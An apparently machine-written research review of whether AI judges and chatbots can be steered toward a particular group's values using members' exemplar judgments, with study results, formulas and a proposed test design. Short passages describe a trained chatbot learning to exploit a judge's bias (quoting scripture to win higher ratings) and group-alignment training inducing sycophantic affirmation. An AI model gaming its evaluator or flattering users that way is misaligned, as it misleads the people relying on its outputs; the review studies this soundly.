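They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers, which stand for opposite ends of one of six cultural-value scales, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each scale, which made 12 copies. They then ran three tests on new questions:

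- **Default:** which side the model picks when the prompt favours neither.
- **Steering:** whether the model follows a stated principle. A question counts only if the model follows both sides when told to.
- **Recognition:** whether the model can tell which answer expresses a stated principle. Again, it must be right for both sides.

The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1. The last column follows a further round of training on recognition questions alone.

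| | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Can be steered to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognize the right answer. On a smaller number, it could recognize the right answer but didn't give it. Recognition training restored steering while mostly preserving the model's default, so a developer may be able to keep that default and still make the model steerable.

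Dierking and colleagues don't claim to have proved that lost recognition causes lost steering, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. A model that has learned to always pick the trained side will fail both tests, because passing either one requires picking each side some of the time. The two kinds of prompt are also worded alike, so training on one may carry over to the other.

Free-form answers declined much less. A second model scored them from 1 to 7, where 7 means the answer fully supports the requested side and 4 means it is balanced. When the researchers told Llama to argue for the side its training opposed, its average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Its answers still leaned towards the requested side, even though it almost never chose that side's answer in multiple-choice questions. So part of what it lost may have been the ability to choose between two given answers, which a judge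 needs.

A smaller test on Pew survey questions fits the recognition account less well. The two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. One-sided training reduced steerability from 46% to 31%, even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised both steerability and recognition to about 65%.

Disagreement among annotators only partly kept the model from favoring the majority's side. In one set of runs, the researchers trained Llama by reinforcement learning, using reward models based on simulated annotators. At the strongest setting, Llama picked the majority's side on 92% of questions when the annotators were unanimous, 93% when a quarter of them disagreed, and 70% when they split 55/45. A chatbot trained on pooled preferences could therefore develop a firm default from a fairly modest majority.

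All of this steering used written principles, so applying the results to exemplars is an inference. A judge that can't tell which of two replies gives more weight to the sanctity of life may not find the pattern in members' ratings based on that value. But an exemplar directly shows which reply members preferred, so it might work where a written principle fails. The training was also deliberately one-sided, while commercial models are trained on many goals at once.

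### Tests on frontier models

More recent evidence shows that instruction tuning doesn't stop large models from learning from a person's judgments. In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 169 people whether they were comfortable with nine versions of a message that disclosed private information, in each of about ten situations. Models then predicted a person's decisions in a new situation. A prompt with six of that person's past situations contained 54 real yes-or-no judgments.

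Going from one past situation to six raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 65.4% to 72.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 65.7% to 72.0%. Most of the gain came by the fourth situation, but both were still improving slightly at the sixth. Smaller models often levelled off or declined. Qwen3 8B, for example, lost a point between four situations and six. All of these models were instruction-tuned, so size and general ability seem to strongly affect how well a tuned model uses exemplars. Guo and colleagues didn't compare base versions, so it is unclear whether the frontier models would have learned more without the tuning.

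Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared exemplars with written instructions by having 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write a prompt telling an AI how to choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of choices in 13 new pairs when given the person's earlier choices, and 71% when given their prompt. Two earlier choices were enough to match the prompt. Prompts written by a model worked about as well as the earlier choices, so the participants' prompts did worse mainly because of how people described themselves.

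The results with GPT-5.4 were similar, except that Claude followed the written prompt more often when the prompt and the past choices pointed to different answers. If a developer gives a judge both a page about the denomination's values and ratings that contradict it, which of the two the judge follows may depend on which company's model it is. But choices between lotteries involve attitudes to risk rather than moral values, so a model's default may be easier to override there.

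### Which kind of model to use

The best kind of model depends on the output a developer needs. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy, using group labels without exemplars. In one test, the models answered in their own words as individual members of a group. Another model sorted these answers into the survey's categories, and the researchers pooled them. In the other test, the models stated what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers.

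| Model | Pooled answers: base | Pooled answers: instruction-tuned | Stated percentages: base | Stated percentages: instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | – | 0.142 |

When the researchers pooled individual answers, the base models did far better than the instruction-tuned models but barely better than giving every answer an equal share, which scores 0.271. The instruction-tuned models were usually better at stating percentages, and Claude Opus 4.6 beat everything else. In the pooled answers, the base models made groups about 70% as different from one another as they really are, while the instruction-tuned models made them about twice as different.

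The effect of instruction tuning also depends on how divided the group is. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions at predicting people's answers, using the readout that better suited each version. On a scale where predicting equal shares for every answer scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100, instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The advantage disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8 (0 means everyone agrees and 1 means answers are evenly spread), and the base models did better on the most divisive questions. The imaginary 60/30/10 split has a normalised entropy of 0.82, close to where the advantage ends.

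Hu and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning gained 6.5 points overall, probably through better instruction-following, and lost 1.7 by narrowing the spread of answers. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models matched or beat their base versions on knowledge of real-world distributions, although all of them did poorly. Neither comparison used exemplars, which might reduce a base model's disadvantage by showing it the task.

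For most developers, the sensible starting point is the strongest instruction-tuned model available, asked to state percentages. It can follow detailed rating rules, and the evidence for small base models doesn't show that they would beat a much more capable tuned model. A base model better suits a developer who uses one prompt per member and averages the answer probabilities. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that base models give many more invalid responses to survey questions, so they need a strict answer format. A Spectrum-tuned model also suits this method and keeps to the permitted answers better, but the developer has to run it and may have to train it.

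A developer can check whether a judge is steerable by reversing the ratings in its exemplars, so that "poor" becomes "good" and vice versa. If the judge's ratings of new replies hardly change, they come mostly from its default and not from the members' judgments.

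## Whether the gains carry over to judging AI responses

Real judgments also help an AI judge predict which of two chatbot responses a person prefers, but most gains are only a few percentage points, and some tests found none. The main tests predicted the choices of individual raters, not groups, so applying their results to a denomination involves some extrapolation.

### Why responses are harder than survey questions

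A survey question about assisted dying asks only for a view on assisted dying. A member who compares two replies about it also weighs their accuracy, clarity, tone and length, and may pick the clearer reply despite disliking its theology. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, point out that a choice alone doesn't show whether content or presentation decided it. To learn that members care about the sanctity of life, a judge needs several choices between a reply that better reflects that value and one that is clearer.

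This also limits how much steering can achieve. Suppose values decide only a fifth of comparisons, and in those, 65% of members prefer the reply that most of the public would reject. Switching from a judge that follows the public to one that follows the members would raise agreement with members on these comparisons from 35% to 65%. A 30-point improvement on a fifth of comparisons is 6 points overall, so a developer who measures a gain of 4 points may already have most of the available improvement.

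Each exemplar is also longer than a survey answer, because it contains a conversation and two full replies, so fewer fit in a prompt.

Ties are common too. In *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), trained raters called two responses equally harmless 44% of the time and equally helpful 31% of the time. Many studies leave such cases out. Ryan and colleagues dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10 points out of 100. *PEARL* (2026) kept 18.5% of the interactions in the PRISM chatbot data, after requiring four candidate replies and a spread in ratings of more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on the remaining cases is weak evidence of how a judge would handle an ordinary pair of replies, which people often rate about the same.

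### Past choices against a demographic profile

Ryan and colleagues tested whether exemplars or labels better help an AI judge predict people's real choices between chatbot responses. They used conversations from PRISM and kept the pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. One prompt gave the judge the user's demographics, and another gave it some of the user's own past choices. To select these exemplars, they had the judge try to explain and predict each past choice. They kept only the choices it predicted correctly, with its explanations, and then picked the set that most helped it predict other choices by the same user. The table shows how often three Llama models picked the response the user preferred, where guessing would score 50%.

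| Model | No information | Demographics | User's past choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.7% | 55.0% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 54.1% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 53.9% | 57.8% |

Past choices raised the largest model's accuracy by 3.4 points, while demographics didn't help it. Only demographics helped the smallest model. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the 8B model's results don't show whether past choices or demographics help more. All the scores are low partly because Ryan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs.

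A written description of the user did worse than the choices themselves. When the 70B model summarised the user's past choices as a short persona, its accuracy was 53.8%, no better than with no information.

### Thirty-two raters and their reasons

PersonaJudge (He et al.) is the most detailed test of exemplars for judging AI responses. In it, 32 professional annotators made 4,200 judgments comparing pairs of responses from Anthropic's public Helpful and Harmless dataset, with "neutral" as a full third option. For each criterion, 21 annotators made 100 judgments each, covering 700 conversations with three judgments per conversation. Ten annotators worked on both criteria.

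The raters then watched a replay of their own session and explained each decision aloud. The software had also recorded their clicks, scrolling and pauses. An exemplar contained a verdict and could also include the rater's reasons, the interface record or both.

For each rater and criterion, the researchers drew exemplars from 40 of the judgments and tested the judge on the other 60. The judge answered in two steps:

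1. It predicted whether the rater had a preference at all. Where possible, half of the exemplars were neutral.
2. If it predicted a preference, it then predicted which response the rater preferred, using exemplars split evenly between the two positions.

The researchers tested all 64 combinations of the four exemplar types, four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier) and four exemplar counts (one, two, four or eight). The first five rows below are averages.

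| What the judge received | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Verdicts and interface record | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Verdicts, reasons and interface record | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Best set-up: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight verdicts with reasons | 58.1% | 55.8% |

Verdicts alone raised accuracy by 3.7 points on harmlessness and only 0.5 on helpfulness. With the rater's reasons, the gains were 5.3 and 4.1 points. The best set-up beat the same model without exemplars by 9.9 and 5.8 points. These two figures are probably too high, because He and colleagues used the same test cases to pick the best of 64 set-ups. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only three set-ups were significantly better than no exemplars on harmlessness, and none on helpfulness.

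Accuracy levelled off after four exemplars. On harmlessness it was 44.4% with one, 47.2% with two, 50.0% with four and 50.3% with eight, and on helpfulness it was 51.9% with both four and eight. The best set-up still improved by about a point between four and eight. The test stopped at eight, so it doesn't show whether 200 would do better.

Raters took just under a minute to give a verdict and about five more minutes to explain it. In the time needed for eight verdicts with reasons, a rater could give about 50 without them. He and colleagues didn't compare those two options, so a developer with a fixed budget would have to test them.

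### What the exemplars taught

The gain depended on using the rater's own judgments as exemplars. With these, accuracy averaged 47.7% on harmlessness and 51.5% on helpfulness. With another rater's exemplars, it averaged 45.0% and 47.1% on the same cases. Another rater's exemplars did no better than no exemplars, and they seem to have lowered accuracy on helpfulness.

On harmlessness, using the rater's own exemplars gave no advantage with one exemplar and an advantage of about 4 points with four or eight, as one would expect if the judge was learning about the person. On helpfulness, the advantage was already 4 points with one exemplar. Part of that may come from a rule that stopped the judge from predicting "neutral" for two raters who hardly ever chose it.

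But the method didn't significantly beat always guessing the rater's most common verdict. Averaged over all 64 set-ups, it was 1.9 points worse than this guess on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness (p = 0.14). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method because He and colleagues balanced the exemplars, which removed most of the information about how often the rater gives each verdict. The guess uses only that information. The best set-up scored 8 to 9 points above the guess, but the researchers didn't test that difference.

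The published figures allow a rough calculation of where the gain came from, again averaged over all set-ups.

| Cases | Harmlessness: no exemplars | Harmlessness: exemplars | Helpfulness: no exemplars | Helpfulness: exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater had a preference | 78–80% | 58% | 69–72% | 63% |
| Rater was neutral | 0–3% | 36% | 0–6% | 24% |

Without exemplars, the judges almost never answered "neutral". With exemplars, they correctly predicted some of the neutral verdicts but also labelled many real preferences neutral, and they picked the wrong response about as often as before. On average, the judges got better at predicting when a rater would see no difference, but not at predicting which response the rater would choose. This makes the improvement less useful to a developer who wants to know which replies a denomination prefers.

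He and colleagues also looked at cases where a rater disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged the pair. The judge gave the rater's exact verdict in 37% of these cases on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness. Always giving the majority verdict would score zero here, but picking among the three answers at random would score 33%, so this is weak evidence that the judge captured individual views.

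People who often disagreed with others or often chose "neutral" were harder to predict. The pattern for "neutral" was especially strong on helpfulness, where the correlation between a rater's use of "neutral" and the judge's accuracy was −0.89. A pooled estimate for a denomination would therefore be least reliable for its undecided members and its dissenters.

### More consistent is not more faithful

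*PersonaJudge* used at most eight exemplars. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used up to 512, but measured something else. In that study, GPT-4o rated another model's answers to 200 school maths problems on a scale from 1 to 10. The exemplars were GPT-4o's own earlier ratings and explanations, and included no human judgments.

When GPT-4o rated the answers twice without exemplars, nearly half of its ratings changed. Exemplars made the two runs agree more often, although the improvement stopped before 256 exemplars. Exemplars with problems and answers but no ratings hardly helped. Agreement between runs doesn't make ratings accurate, since a judge that gives every answer an 8 is perfectly consistent. Song and colleagues also report that the quality of the evaluations rose, but GPT-4o judged that too. Their experiment shows that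 a long prompt can make a judge's ratings more consistent, but it can't show that the ratings become closer to any group's.

Two tests against real people's judgments were discouraging. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with human raters on 29 tasks, such as grading summaries, translations and the safety of medical replies. The researchers added one example of each possible rating to the prompt, using only cases on which the human raters had agreed. Average agreement rose by 0.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.1% for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4% for Llama 3 70B. The effects varied widely between tasks, and Claude's agreement on the fluency of summaries rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. The researchers suspect that the longer prompts made the instructions harder to follow.

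A correction applied after the judge had answered worked much better. It uses up to 100 human ratings to learn which human rating usually goes with each of the judge's ratings, then replaces the judge's rating with that human rating. In the medical task, the models labelled many messages "non-serious" that a nurse had labelled "not medical". After the correction replaced the first label with the second, agreement rose from 6–11% to 68–80%. But all three models reached nearly the same score on some tasks, such as 80% on fluency, which suggests that the correction often just gave the most common human rating. The correction doesn't use the reply itself, so it can't help distinguish two replies that the judge rated the same.

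Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, interviewed 21 researchers as they used an AI tool that writes personalised literature reports. Four AI judges then predicted whether a user had been satisfied with particular parts of the output. None did significantly better than always giving the most common answer, and their performance did not clearly differ between prompts with zero, three and six examples. The test was hard because it paired each output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one of them as similar in style as possible. Six examples may also be too few to convey what a researcher wants from a report. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about using a judge to predict satisfaction with long texts.

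### Scoring attributes instead of picking a winner

If a bare choice hides its reason, a developer can have the judge score each possible reason separately. Adams and colleagues do this with a method they call few-shot comparative regression:

1. Choose attributes, such as care, authority and sanctity, or helpfulness and verbosity.
2. For each attribute, give the judge a definition and five similar cases with their scores. The cases must between them cover every level of the scale.
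3. Have the judge give reasons and then score all the candidate responses on that attribute together.
4. Compare each response's scores with a target profile and pick the closest.

If $s_a$ is a response's score on attribute *a* and $t_a$ is the target, the distance is

$$d=\sqrt{\sum_a (s_a-t_a)^2}$$

Suppose the target is 1 for sanctity and 0 for liberty. A reply scoring 0.8 and 0.4 is 0.45 away from the target, and a reply scoring 0.5 and 0.1 is 0.51 away, so the method picks the first. The judge never chooses a winner, which leaves less room for its own preferences. The developer can also reuse the scores for another denomination by changing only the target.

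Exemplars raised this method's accuracy slightly, by 0.4 to 1.9 points across two small models and two datasets, to between 55% and 56%. Exemplars that showed only which response was right for the target didn't help a judge that chose directly, and lowered its accuracy in three of the four tests. Model size mattered more than exemplars. With Llama 3.3 70B, on a dataset of response quality, attribute scoring reached 68%, compared with 57% for a judge given the target in words.

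The targets in these tests were made-up combinations of scores, not real people's views, and Adams and colleagues left out ties. A developer would still have to find the denomination's profile. One way is to score the cases that members have already judged and look for the target that best reproduces their verdicts. But if the chosen attributes don't include members' real reasons, no target will fit their verdicts well.

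### How to test a judge for one group

None of these studies tests exactly what the developer needs to know, which is whether a judge with members' exemplars predicts members' verdicts on new replies better than cheaper methods do. A suitable test would go as follows:

1. Have several members judge each of a few hundred pairs of replies, with ties allowed. Have outsiders judge the same pairs.
2. Hold back a quarter of the pairs, and also hold back some members, whose verdicts never enter a prompt.
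3. Run the judge on the held-back pairs with no information, with the group's name, with members' exemplars, and with outsiders' exemplars for the same cases. Show each pair in both orders.
4. Work out the score for always giving the members' commonest verdict.
5. Work out how well members predict one another, which gives a ceiling.

The wrong-group exemplars matter most on pairs where the two groups disagree. The exemplars should keep the natural mix of verdicts, or the judge will lose information that guessing the most common verdict relies on.

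Scores mean little without the ceiling. If the most popular verdict on each pair accounts for 62% of members on average, no single verdict per pair can match more than 62% of their judgments. Suppose always saying "neutral" matches 45% and the judge matches 51%. The judge has then achieved

$$\frac{\text{judge}-\text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{baseline}}=\frac{51-45}{62-45}\approx 35\%$$

of the possible improvement.

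The ceiling is easy to overestimate when few people judge each case. In *PersonaJudge*, the majority verdict of three raters matched an individual rater's 80% of the time on harmlessness and 77% on helpfulness. These figures are inflated because each rater's own verdict counted towards the majority. Even raters answering at random would match it 71% of the time wherever a majority existed. The same data imply that two raters gave the same verdict on at most about 60% of cases for harmlessness and 53% for helpfulness. The best set-up's 58% and 56% are therefore roughly what another rater would achieve.

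A judge that imitates one member at a time can't be expected to match that member's verdicts more often than the member repeats them when asked again a few weeks later. He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure this consistency.

The test also has to be large enough. If two prompts give different results on a fifth of the verdicts, the standard error of the gap between them is about $\sqrt{0.2/n}$. With 500 held-back verdicts that is 2 points, so a gain of 4 points would be just about detectable. In practice, detecting it would take more verdicts, because those from the same member or on the same pair aren't independent.

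### From the judge's errors to the chatbot

When a developer trains a chatbot on a judge's verdicts, the effect of an error depends on whether it is random or always goes the same way. In the usual model of preferences, if a share *p* of verdicts favour reply A over reply B, the reward model learns a reward gap of

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Training then multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving A by the same factor as before, $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where β is higher for stronger training. The table assumes that 60% of members prefer A, β is 10, and the chatbot initially gives A and B equally often.

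| Judge | Verdicts for A | Reward gap | Trained chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| Reverses one verdict in five at random | 56% | 0.24 | 92% |
| Systematically favours B | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

Random errors shrink the reward gap, but the reply most members prefer still gets the higher reward, and the developer can compensate with stronger training. The systematic error is only 15 points, but it turns a chatbot that nearly always gives that reply into one that seldom does. More verdicts from the same judge would only make the reward model more likely to score the wrong reply higher. Even with the accurate judge, the chatbot almost never gives the reply that 40% of members prefer.

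Some systematic errors are easy to remove. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reports that a GPT-6 model, judging on behalf of described personas, favoured whichever answer came first, enough to turn an even choice into roughly 56% to 62% for the first answer. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels out this bias. It wouldn't cancel out a bias towards balanced replies about assisted dying, because changing the order doesn't change how balanced a reply is.

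Training the chatbot can also make the judge's errors more frequent. If the judge overrates replies that quote scripture, the chatbot will learn to quote scripture more often, and soon the judge will overrate most of its replies. A test on the original replies would miss this, so members need to rate samples of the chatbot's new replies during training.

Ties cause a separate problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a chatbot on pairs of replies without a separate reward model, needs a winner and a loser for each pair. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a project that used DPO to train an image generator on a community's comparisons. Participants could answer "neutral", so the project had to reduce their judgments to a single preference per pair. How a project does this affects the result. If 30% of members prefer A, 20% prefer B and 50% are neutral,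 dropping the neutral verdicts puts A's share at 60%, while splitting them evenly puts it at 55%. With the numbers above, the trained chatbot would produce A 98% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second.

No published study seems to have trained a chatbot on the verdicts of a judge steered by a group's real judgments. The closest is probably *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which used no such judge. The researchers had a model write replies arguing for each answer to Pew survey questions, and treated the reply for a group's most common answer as the preferred one. They trained four small models with DPO for each of 13 American groups, such as Democrats, women and people on low incomes.

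On new questions where groups' most common answers differed, the trained models picked their own group's answer 41% of the time, up from 29%, and another group's 28% of the time. With only a label in the prompt, the figures were 30% and 28%. So real answers can steer a chatbot towards a particular group, at least when it is trained on them directly rather than through a judge. The models matched Democrats better than Republicans before training, and training roughly doubled that gap.

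Training also changed behaviour unrelated to the survey questions. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues gave the models online posts about personal conflicts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Models trained on Republicans' answers affirmed the posters less than before training, and most models trained on Democrats' answers affirmed them more. A developer who trains a chatbot for a denomination should therefore also have members rate its replies on subjects the exemplars didn't cover.
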